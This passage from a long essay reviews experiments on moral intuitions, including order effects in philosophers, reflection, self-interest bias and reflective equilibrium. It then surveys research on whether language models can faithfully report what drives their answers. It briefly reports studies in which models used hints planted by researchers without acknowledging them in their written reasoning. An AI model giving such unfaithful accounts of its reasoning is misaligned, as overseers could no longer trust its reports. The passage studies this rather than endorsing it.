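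The second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), makes this defence harder to sustain. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop, a case like Evan's in which a lever drops the victim. The researchers told half the participants to reflect, asking them to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

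Participants gave Switch and Push the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. The researchers found no reliable difference between philosophers and the comparison group. The order effect was no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, those who called themselves experts on it, or those who said their opinion had been stable beforehand. These subgroups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference, but their order effects tended to be larger.

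Telling people to reflect changed their verdicts. They took about twice as long to answer as people who weren't told to reflect, rated Push and Drop as somewhat worse, and gave the two cases equal ratings less often (39% against 54%). But the order of the cases affected their verdicts just as much.

The same participants showed a well-known framing effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read descriptions of the options in terms of lives saved, and others in terms of deaths. In this and a similar scenario, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 79% when they read about deaths. For the comparison group, the figures were 43% and 83%. Most of the philosophers had heard of framing effects, but those who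 claimed expertise in them were no less affected.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects in philosophers. The evidence that order also affects which principles they endorse is weaker. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. But only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of 2012 and did not know about the earlier research, too few to rule out the original result.

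A different finding from 2015 suggests how reflecting on one's verdicts could hide their source. Among the non-philosophers, 60% of those who had judged Push endorsed double effect, compared with 50% of those who had judged Drop. The victim's death is a means in both cases, so double effect gives no reason to treat them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think that the physical push made people's verdicts on the two cases differ more, and that people then explained the difference with a principle about means and side effects. If so, people attributed some of the influence of physical contact to double effect. Philosophers showed a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction.

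### More time and a more reflective mood

Greene's theory predicts that people who reflect more will more often accept sacrificing one person to save several. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tested this in 2012 with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, which they expected to make people more reflective. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who did the puzzles before judging three dilemmas rated the sacrifices at 3.77 out of 7 for acceptability, compared with 3.25 for people who judged the dilemmas first.

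*Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2023) reports two failed attempts to repeat this. In Fereday's 2019 attempt, the averages were 3.54 with the puzzles first and 3.66 with the dilemmas first. Pereira, a doctoral student, tested 160 people, using mostly new puzzles in case participants knew the old ones, and found averages of 2.74 and 2.96, respectively. The margin of error for the difference ran from a decrease of 0.63 to an increase of 0.17, which excludes the original increase of 0.52. Neither attempt copied the original puzzles exactly, but an effect that depended on three particular puzzles would not tell us much about reflection.

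Hurrying or distracting people should have the opposite effect. A few small experiments found that it did, including one with 67 people under time pressure. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested the idea with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Participants judged four dilemmas, including versions of Denise's and Frank's, and chose whether to keep money or give it to charity. In one experiment they answered either under time pressure or after a delay, and in the other with or without a distracting mental task. Neither time pressure nor distraction changed their moral judgements or how much they gave.

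This result fits Haidt's view that reasoning mostly defends judgments people have already made. But people with more time may not have used it to reflect. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, mention this kind of failure as one reason experiments on reflection have been hard to replicate.

People who are generally more reflective do accept such sacrifices more often, and this correlation has held up better. However, earlier studies found that these people tend to call the sacrifice permissible but not required, whereas a strict utilitarian would call it required. Gouiran and Cova suggest that more reflective people are more lenient. In two studies with 455 and 428 people, more reflective participants were also more tolerant of minor wrongs, and this tolerance helped explain their answers to the dilemmas. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that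 people reasoned their way to their verdicts.

### Looking for reasons before judging

Having time to think is different from using it to look for reasons. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, told some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers before giving them, and told others to go with their gut. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas. In some, the act broke a moral norm, and in others a norm called for it. The act did more good than harm in half of the dilemmas and more harm than good in the rest.

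The pattern of a group's answers gives estimates of three numbers between 0 and 1. C measures sensitivity to consequences, N measures sensitivity to norms, and I measures a general preference for doing nothing. In a case like Frank's, where the act breaks a norm but does more good than harm, the model predicts:

chance of accepting the act = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

People accept the act if consequences decide their judgement. They may also accept it if neither consequences nor norms decide it and they happen to favour acting.

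In three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 people, thinking about reasons raised N but had no consistent effect on C or I. In the first experiment, it made no significant difference to how often people accepted acts like Frank's. This can happen even when N rises, because people who thought about reasons in that experiment were also more willing to act, and the two changes can cancel out. For example, if C is 0.2, N is 0.3 and I is 0.5, the chance of acceptance is 48%. If N rises to 0.4 and I falls to 0.42, the chance is still 48%. A study that used only trolley cases could easily miss such changes.

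In the third experiment of *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), one group paused to think about their intuitions instead of their reasons. Their sensitivity to norms did not rise in the same way as when people looked for reasons. The effect of looking for reasons didn't depend on how long people took, so what people think about seems to matter more than how long they think.

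The timing probably matters too. Ng and colleagues contrast their results with experiments in which people chose first and then evaluated reasons for and against their choice, which rarely changed their minds. There is therefore better evidence for the effect of thinking of reasons before judging than for that of extra time or reasons considered afterwards, but it shows only that verdicts change. Whether people should give more weight to norms is an ethical question. Participants in the first experiment also knew they would have to justify some of their answers, so they may have preferred verdicts that were easy to defend.

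### Warning people about self-interest

Self-interest offers a clearer test of improvement, since few people think a cheat is more honest because his cheating benefits them. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tried to reduce self-interest bias in five preregistered studies, reported in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*.

In the first study, 688 people did a typing task and were told that they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant. A "decider" then divided a penalty between the two. For some people, the decider fairly took 75p from them and 25p from the other participant. For the rest, the decider unfairly did the reverse. Both the decider and the other participant were fictitious. Half the participants had first read about self-interest bias and how to avoid it by judging people according to norms such as fairness.

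| | Unfair decider who favoured the participant | Fair decider who did not |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson (average moral rating out of 7) | 4.35 | 3.88 |
| Lesson about the bias | 4.06 | 4.32 |

The lesson may have made people less biased without making them impartial, although Lu and colleagues conclude that it eliminated the bias. Afterwards, people no longer preferred the unfair decider. But an impartial judge should rate the fair decider higher, and the difference of 0.26 points was not significant.

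The next three studies, with 2,239 people in total, tested accountability, having to justify one's judgements to someone else. Participants expected to explain their ratings in writing or in a recorded interview, and some had to refer to norms of justice. None of this reduced the bias. Lu and colleagues suggest that people who don't know they are biased can easily find a respectable defence of their verdict, so asking for one may only encourage rationalisation. This explanation is plausible, but the studies didn't test it. Online participants may also have felt too anonymous to worry about the interview, even though most said they expected it.

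The fifth study combined accountability with the lesson that had worked before. Its 641 participants read about offences such as cheating in an exam or taking bribes, and the stories differed only in who benefited. Participants rated offenders at 3.04 when the offence would benefit the participants themselves and 2.67 when it would not, and neither the lesson nor accountability reliably reduced the gap. Lu and colleagues think the lesson may have appeared to work in the first study because that study compared an unfair act with a fair one. The fifth study is a better test of self-interest because the offence stayed the same. But the researchers chose its sample size to detect the bias itself, so they could have missed a modest reduction.

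### Changed verdicts and better self-knowledge

None of these experiments tested whether reflection or expertise helped people know what had influenced them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recorded ratings and principles, but did not ask the philosophers whether the order of the cases had affected their answers. Ng and colleagues measured choices. Lu and colleagues came closest by asking people who had read the lesson whether two statements about self-interest bias were true. At least 93% answered each correctly, but someone can understand the bias and still think it affects only other people.

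Other work offers a few hints that self-knowledge can improve. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, people who had read moral philosophy gave sufficient justifications somewhat more often, although the coders could not check whether the difference a person named had produced her verdict. Morris proposes that training attention would make reports more accurate. This proposal has some suggestive support, but nobody seems to have tried such training on moral intuitions.

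Comparing closely matched cases may be the most useful kind of reflection for finding a hidden factor. It helped people name physical contact as a factor in the 2006 experiment, and even if they only inferred its influence, they had a chance to reconsider. The method works only if a person has two verdicts to compare. A philosopher who has judged Push before Switch cannot go back and judge Switch first, so she cannot see how the order affected her answer.

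## Should a moral intuition be trusted when its source is unknown?

Someone who cannot see what produced her moral intuition still has to decide how much to rely on it. A sceptic could argue that she should rely on it very little:

1. Some moral intuitions respond to factors that the people who have them would reject on reflection.
2. People cannot tell by introspection which of their intuitions these are.
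3. So an unchecked moral intuition gives little reason to think that an act really is right or wrong.

The first step is true. People's verdicts change with the order of the cases and with whether a case involves physical contact, which many people reject as a reason once they notice its influence. The second step is plausible. People have shown some insight into how they choose homes and films, but nobody has shown that people can reliably say which factors produced a moral intuition.

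Even if some moral intuitions are distorted and we can't tell which, it doesn't follow that we should distrust every intuition whose source is unknown. Some banknotes are forged, and most of us can't tell which by looking, but we sensibly accept unchecked banknotes because forgeries are rare. The sceptic also has to argue either that distorted intuitions are common or that they are concentrated in some recognisable group. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued for something like the first claim, and Peter Singer and Joshua Greene for the second.

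### Killing at close range

Singer (2005) points out in *Ethics and Intuitions* that for most of human evolution, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. He thinks they developed an immediate emotional reaction against such violence, and that the idea of pushing a man off a footbridge triggers it. Killing someone by switching a train to another track has been possible for only a century or two, which is too short a time for people to evolve a reaction to it. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He concludes that there is probably no principle that justifies accepting the switch and rejecting the push, and that one should push the man because one death is a lesser tragedy than five.

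Greene uses a similar argument against deontology, a family of theories that hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the best consequences. Its main rival, consequentialism, holds that only consequences matter. In a 2008 essay, Greene argued that typically deontological intuitions "reflect the influence of morally irrelevant factors". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions*, he regards the reaction to close-up harm as a "contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history".

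The appeal to evolution is the weakest part of this case. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) objects that consequentialist intuitions presumably evolved too, as did our ability to do mathematics and science. Singer thinks the intuition that five deaths are worse than one is different, because evolution gave people little concern for strangers as such, and he calls it a rational intuition. But even if evolution didn't produce it, that wouldn't make it rational, because intuitions can have other sources. Singer himself says that many people's intuitions about suicide and euthanasia come from a Christian upbringing and may outlast their belief in Christianity.

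Singer has also relied on an intuition about a single case. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out that his 1972 argument for giving to famine relief starts from the claim that a man should save a drowning child even if doing so muddies his suit. Singer then uses this claim to support a general principle about preventing bad things.

### What the psychology contributes

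Berker thinks Singer and Greene's best argument needs only two premises: that deontological intuitions respond to how close and personal a harm is, and that these features are morally irrelevant. The second premise is a moral judgement, which no experiment can establish. Berker concludes that the neuroscience contributes nothing, since the argument would be just as strong if the intuitions had nothing to do with emotion.

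He imagines discovering that a brain region active when people make a particular logical error is also active when they have the intuition that killing babies is wrong. That would be no reason to give up the intuition. If we then found that the intuition rested on the same confusion as the logical error, we should give it up, but because of the confusion, not the brain scan.

This is convincing about brain scans, but it would go too far as an objection to psychology in general. Berker allows that neuroscience can give hints about what intuitions respond to, and compares this to a friend suggesting a theorem that might help with a proof, a hint you no longer need once you have the proof. But the claim that contact affects people's verdicts on Frank always depends on evidence about people, and without that evidence, the judgement that contact is irrelevant doesn't discredit their verdicts.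 *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) accordingly draws on experiments about what influences intuitive judgements as well as on neuroscience.

Berker also doubts that Singer and Greene have found the factor that deontological intuitions respond to. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading for five people on a giant turntable. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, although this kills someone at close range. Greene has admitted that his original definition of personal harm was wrong. Berker suspects that once we know the right factor, it may no longer seem irrelevant. For example, the bystander's death is a side effect, so Kamm's verdict fits the doctrine of double effect.

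Even if these deontological intuitions respond to something irrelevant, that is a reason to prefer consequentialist intuitions only if those are more reliable. Deontologists will reply that consequentialist intuitions overlook something relevant, such as the fact that a benefit to five people does not compensate the one who dies. Deciding who is right takes further moral argument.

### How often would the verdict have been different?

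Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified even if the believer cannot infer them from anything else. As Demaree-Cotton (2014) explains in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, he argues that moral intuitions are often subject to framing effects, meaning that they change with the wording or order of cases. He holds that intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where this happens, and that we ought to know that it happens. He concludes that in those circumstances our intuitions aren't justified unless other beliefs confirm them.

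If someone would call an act wrong under one description and permissible under another that differs only in wording, we can know that one of the answers is mistaken without knowing which.

Demaree-Cotton replies that it matters how often framing changes the answer. In one experiment she discusses, participants read about Nick, who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Of those who read about a stranger first and then a friend, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. She infers that the order determined the answers of 22% of people and that the other 78% would have answered the same either way. Across the significant framing effects she reviews, an average of about 80% of people would answer the same either way. Sinnott-Armstrong considers a 45% chance of error too high for a belief to be justified, and Demaree-Cotton thinks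 80% reliability may well be enough.

The 22% is a minimum, because people who changed their answers in opposite directions would cancel out. In the most extreme case, 34% would say that lying to the friend is worse only if the stranger came first, and 12% only if the friend came first. The results would be the same, but 46% of people would be changing their answers. However, a person whose answer depends on the order is right in one of the two orders. If 22% of people are like this, order adds an average of only 11 percentage points to the error rate.

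A more serious problem is that the 80% measures only consistency. Someone who condemns Frank only because he touches his victim might do so however a researcher words or orders the cases. She would count as reliable on this measure even if contact is morally irrelevant. Real situations may also involve several framing effects at once. If three of them each left 80% of judgements unchanged and worked independently, only about half of all judgements would stay the same under all three. Demaree-Cotton knows of no research on how such effects combine.

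However, moral dilemmas may exaggerate the problem because they are unusual and hard to judge. Outside ethics, framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes, and it probably has little effect on the belief that torturing a child is wrong. Hermann (2017) accordingly criticises Sinnott-Armstrong for inferring from a high general error rate that every moral belief needs to be confirmed.

Sinnott-Armstrong also presents intuitionists with a dilemma, which *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* summarises before arguing that it fails. If we have no reason to think that any of our moral beliefs are reliably formed, they are unjustified. If we do have such a reason, it supports the beliefs, so their justification depends on inference. Demaree-Cotton answers that removing a doubt about a belief is different from supplying the grounds for it. Suppose you see a red wall and then learn that there is no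 red lamp in the room. Your grounds for believing that the wall is red are still that you can see it. This rescues intuitionism as a theory of justification, but anyone with a serious doubt about an intuition still has to look into that doubt.

### Considerations instead of verdicts

Some intuitionists never relied on verdicts about cases. W. D. Ross thought it self-evident that certain considerations count for or against an act, for instance that having made a promise is a reason to keep it. He did not think it self-evident what a person should do after weighing all the considerations. Dabbagh (2021) argues in *Intuitions about moral relevance* that evidence about verdicts does not undermine this kind of intuitionism.

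In 2018 James Andow tested intuitions about which considerations count, such as whether an innocent bystander's death counts against pushing him in front of a trolley. Framing had little or no effect on the answers, but in one experiment only 72% agreed that the death counts against pushing him. Dabbagh suspected that some participants thought they were being asked whether the push was wrong overall. When he made the question clearer, agreement rose to about 90%, which was about the same as the share who could work out who was smallest when told that Peter is taller than Alex and Alex is taller than Max.

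This is a good defence of claims that almost nobody disputes. Singer can agree that the bystander's death counts against pushing him, because Singer thinks only that five other deaths count for more. Philosophers disagree about whether, and how much, it also matters that the bystander is used as a means. Ross's self-evident principles don't include a rule for weighing considerations against each other.

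Intuitions about general considerations may also depend on verdicts about cases. Ross thought that people come to see the truth of a general principle by reflecting on particular cases, so a distorted verdict could lead to a distorted principle. The order in which philosophers considered cases may have affected their endorsement of double effect in this way, although the later evidence is weaker. Ross also once thought it self-evident that pleasure is intrinsically good, but later thought it self-evident that pleasure is not intrinsically good.

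### The nurse and the sick baby

People recognise faces and notice ungrammatical sentences without knowing how they do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we do many simple calculations unconsciously, and that this does not make them irrational. So a judgement can be reliable even when its source is unknown.

In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care about Them?*, Allman and Woodward (2008) think that some moral intuitions are like other accurate judgments that people make before they can explain them. They describe a nurse who noticed that a premature baby "just looked funny". A less experienced colleague thought the baby was stable, but the baby had early signs of an infection that would probably have killed her without immediate treatment. In a gambling experiment, people learned to avoid losing decks of cards before they could explain why.

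The nurse learned by judging many babies to be ill or well over the years and then seeing from tests whether she was right. The gamblers could see whether they won or lost. When we mistake a stranger for someone we know, we find out from the stranger's puzzled look. Grammar is different, because what speakers accept largely determines what is grammatical. If morality worked the same way, a society that agreed on persecuting a minority could not be mistaken.

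Ethics has no obvious equivalent of the nurse's tests. Berker points out that we can't call a moral intuition a faulty shortcut without some idea of the right answers. For the same reason, we can't assume it is a good one.

Part of a moral judgement can be tested against events. Allman and Woodward argue that moral decisions depend on predicting how people will feel and react, and that experience can improve these predictions even when we cannot say how. Someone who recoils from a plan to humiliate prisoners may have sensed how deeply it will hurt them and how easily the abuse will spread. Former prisoners can tell her whether she is right. Allman and Woodward therefore give more weight to intuitions about torture from people with experience of it. But experience cannot show in the same way how much the prisoners' suffering should count against the information their captors hope to get.

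This kind of learning offers less support for intuitions about unrealistic cases. Greene similarly argues that conscious reasoning deserves more trust than automatic emotional responses when a problem is unfamiliar. Dale (2020) explains this argument in *Neurons and normativity* and criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. The notion is hard to apply to Frank's case, because everyone has experience of people pushing each other, but hardly anyone has seen someone push one person to save five.

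Agreement between people is another possible check, but Singer notes that a shared evolutionary history could give everyone the same intuitions whether or not they were correct. For example, the influence of personal force was widespread in the 45-country study, but that does not make personal force a good reason for a moral judgment.

We could also identify the factors behind an intuition and ask whether they ought to matter. Answering that question requires another moral judgement, which may have hidden sources too. The sceptic has the same problem. The first step of the sceptical argument is about factors that people reject on reflection, and their rejection is a reason for doubt only if their reflective judgements deserve some trust. So the argument can justify doubts about particular intuitions, but if it discredited every unchecked moral judgement, it would also discredit the judgement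 that contact is irrelevant.

### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls made reflective equilibrium the test of a moral theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with the moral judgements you are most confident of, look for principles that fit them, and revise whichever seems less plausible when the two conflict.

Singer thinks this method mistakenly treats moral judgements like scientific data. A scientific theory has to explain our observations, but a moral theory tells us what to do, and the right one might contradict all our intuitions. Norman Daniels defends a wider version of the method, in which people also consider arguments against their intuitions, including arguments about where those intuitions came from. Singer has no objection if this version allows people to reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks it then has little content. This seems too harsh, because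 a method that allows any conclusion can still require people to consider the evidence and give reasons, as a court must.

A bigger difficulty is that the principle a person states may not be the one her judgements follow. Suppose Mira accepts Denise's act, condemns Frank's and concludes that nobody should use a person as a means. Her principle fits both verdicts, but if she condemned Frank only because he touched the man, that verdict gives her no reason to believe the principle.

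Reflective equilibrium allows her to adopt a principle that has never influenced her judgments, and she may have good reasons to do so. But she shouldn't treat a verdict as support for the principle unless the feature named in the principle influenced that verdict. To find out whether it did, she needs cases where the possible explanations predict different verdicts. Evan uses a man's body without touching him, so if she sees nothing wrong with what Evan does, her objection to Frank probably had little to do with using people.

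Even well-chosen cases can mislead. Singer mentions a well-known counterexample to the principle about using people, in which you can switch a trolley onto a loop of track where a large man's body will stop it before it reaches five others. He says most people would accept switching the trolley, although this uses the man as a means. But in a 2012 experiment by Liao and colleagues, included in Demaree-Cotton's review, 34% of participants who had first judged a case like Denise's denied that switching was permissible, compared with 56% of those who had first judged a case like Frank's. So whether most people accept the counterexample may depend on which case they judged first.

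### What to do about contact and intention

Suppose Mira finds out that both contact and intention influenced her verdict on Frank. Contact is the easier influence to reject. Berker says no reasonable philosopher would claim that it matters in itself whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. If Mira rejects it, she should judge Frank about as harshly as she judges Evan.

This doesn't commit her to Singer's conclusion that Frank should push. She may still think Evan's act is wrong because he uses the man's body. Contact may also have helped her notice that Frank was using the man, as Feltz and May suggest. If so, she can reject contact as a reason and still object that Frank was using the man.

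Many philosophers defend the intention principle even when they know it fits their intuitions. They can point out that Evan's plan fails if the man gets out of the way, so Evan has a reason to make sure the man is hit. Dennis has no such reason and could be glad if the man escaped. A consequentialist will reply that this is a difference between Evan and Dennis and doesn't make one death worse than the other. Singer cites Henry Sidgwick's distinction between whether an act is right and whether we should praise it. We might not want to praise someone who is capable of pushing a stranger to his death, in case he does it again when it saves nobody. Similarly, Mira may be reacting sensibly to Evan as a dangerous kind of person and mistaking that reaction for a judgement about what he should do.

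Participants in the 2006 experiment found intention harder to name than contact, but intention has the better defence. So difficulty in naming a factor is a poor reason to reject it. Mira should still be careful about accepting a defence of intention just because it supports a verdict she already holds, since people can argue fluently even for answers they never gave. She could ask whether she would still find the defence convincing if it condemned something she wanted to permit.

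## Can language models report what drives their moral judgements?

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When asked whether Frank may push the man off the footbridge, it usually gives a verdict and a fluent argument for it. As with people, the argument may justify the verdict well without describing what produced it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer.

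Models are in some ways easier to study than people. Researchers can give a model preferences they have chosen, question it in a fresh conversation where it has no record of its earlier answers, and examine the calculations inside it. But much of this research is about choices of homes, loans and other purchases, and only some of it is about moral questions.

### How a model produces an explanation

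A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the results of the layer before. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

Suppose a model answers "No" about Frank and adds "because he would be using the man as a tool". The model has finished calculating the "No" before it begins the explanation. It then calculates each word of the explanation from the story, the question and the "No", which is now part of the text. These later calculations can draw on intermediate results of the earlier one, but they don't have to. Training teaches models to continue text as people would and to give answers that people rate highly, and a plausible reason can satisfy both aims even if it didn't produce the "No".

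Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, but it may leave out something else that influenced it. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used hints researchers had planted in a question but acknowledged them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, cite a 2025 study that found unfaithful reasoning of this kind in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The result resembles Nisbett and Wilson's and has a similar limitation. A model that doesn't mention a hint might still report its influence correctly if asked.

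### Weights for homes

*Worth the Weight* describes two studies that gave the homes task devised by Cash and Oppenheimer to 436 people and four language models. Participants chose between homes and then reported their weights in two formats. In the first study, the weights reported by OpenAI's GPT-4o matched its choices significantly less well than people's matched theirs. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people. These results suggest that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

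The later models' success doesn't show that they used introspection. A model that chooses homes as a typical buyer would, and then describes what typical buyers care about, will score well even if its description has no connection with its choices.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, blocked this shortcut by training models to have arbitrary preferences. They made up 100 choosers, such as Macbeth, who is buying a condo, and Thor, who is buying a refrigerator. The options always differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew Macbeth's weight for each attribute at random between −100 and 100, so he might strongly prefer low ceilings and mildly dislike natural light.

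The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, training the finished models further on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never stated the weights. Afterwards the models chose between new options on each character's behalf, and the weights fitted to these choices correlated with the random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

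General knowledge couldn't tell the trained models what their weights were, because the weights were random. Most buyers like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to dislike them as to like them, so a model that answered from what buyers usually want would be wrong about as often as right. Consistent with this, when the original models, which hadn't had the extra training, answered the same questions, their reports had almost no correlation with the weights that the trained models were using. The trained models also couldn't work out their weights by looking back at their choices, because each report came in a new conversation.

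| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reports from the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Random weights, after training on reports as well | .74 | .75 |
| The model's own weights for new characters, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| The model's own weights for new characters, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

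A correlation of .54 means that the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, which is far more than guessing would produce but leaves about 71% unaccounted for.

The third row of the table shows the effect of training in self-report. The researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters, as examples of accurate reports, and tested them on the other half. The last two rows cover 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The models relied on their own ideas of what these characters would want, and the training improved these reports too.

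The improvement for new characters is encouraging because we mostly want models to explain things that researchers haven't just trained into them. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random weights. A model can use general knowledge both to choose a cereal and to report on that choice, and the training may partly have taught the models to express that knowledge better on the scale.

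It is also unclear how the models got the random weights right. Plunkett and colleagues accept that learning to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught the models to describe those preferences without introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit the study with strong controls but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring. The same doubt applies to people who settle on a policy for choosing homes and later remember it.

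### Inside the model

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose internal calculations they could examine. The models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models of every size learned to choose as the characters did, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the random weights. Similarly, in Google's Gemma 4 family, the 31-billion-parameter model gave accurate reports but the smaller one did not.

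With better training settings, the largest Qwen3 model learned to make choices that fit the target weights long before it could accurately report what drove those choices. At an early point in training, its choices correlated .82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated only about .25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

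The researchers therefore had two versions of one model that made similar choices but differed greatly in how accurately they reported what drove them. When they switched off what each version had learned, layer by layer, the accurate version proved to depend on layers five or six places earlier than the other did. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that put it into words. In a further experiment that supports this, Qwen3-14B didn't report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

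They then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character, and measured which layers contributed most to choosing and to reporting. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both the accurate and the inaccurate reporters. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The similarity between the layer patterns for choosing and reporting, where 1 means identical, averaged .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the inaccurate ones.

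This is evidence that an accurate report can draw on the same stored preference that produced the choice, a link that is hard to establish in people. The evidence applies to groups of models but not to every individual model, since some that reported accurately had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from a process unrelated to the one that produced its choices. Bortolotti's definition of confabulation covers such cases.

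Other researchers have looked for introspection by comparing models with observers, as Nisbett and Wilson's standard requires, with mixed results. In the experiments of *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on records of it, though they struggled with longer outputs, such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have access to facts about themselves that outsiders lack. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an apparent case of introspection that failed this comparison. A model can seem to know its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, but it tends to report a high temperature whenever the request was for a "crazy" sentence, and a different model that reads the same request and sentence guesses just as well.

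Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a test using moral material. Llama 3.1 models read short confessions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the words did at least as well, so the models' success was not good evidence of introspection.

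### Predicting the next answer

People usually want an explanation in sentences rather than a list of weights. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help someone predict the model's other answers. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should be better able to predict its answer about a similar but younger patient.

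Researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Six datasets concerned practical predictions, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave, and the seventh consisted of driving dilemmas from the Moral Machine. The two cases in a pair usually differed in no more than two features. Five models, four of them also among the 18, acted as predictors. Each read the first case, the tested model's answer to it and the second case, then predicted how the tested model would answer the second case, once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it.

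The raw gain is the increase in the share of correct predictions. Because there is less room for improvement when predictors already do well, Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, which gives a score of 34.7%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they made predictions worse.

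| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Explanations that misled all five predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |

Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. So the explanations contained information about how the models decide, and those from Gemma 3 4B prevented about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

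Much of that information need not have come from self-knowledge. Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected a different answer to the second case, and an explanation might correct this just by making the first answer look well founded. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Models' own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first, so it can't come only from rereading such reasoning. This is good evidence that models' explanations contain a little information that another model couldn't supply.

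### Four men and four women

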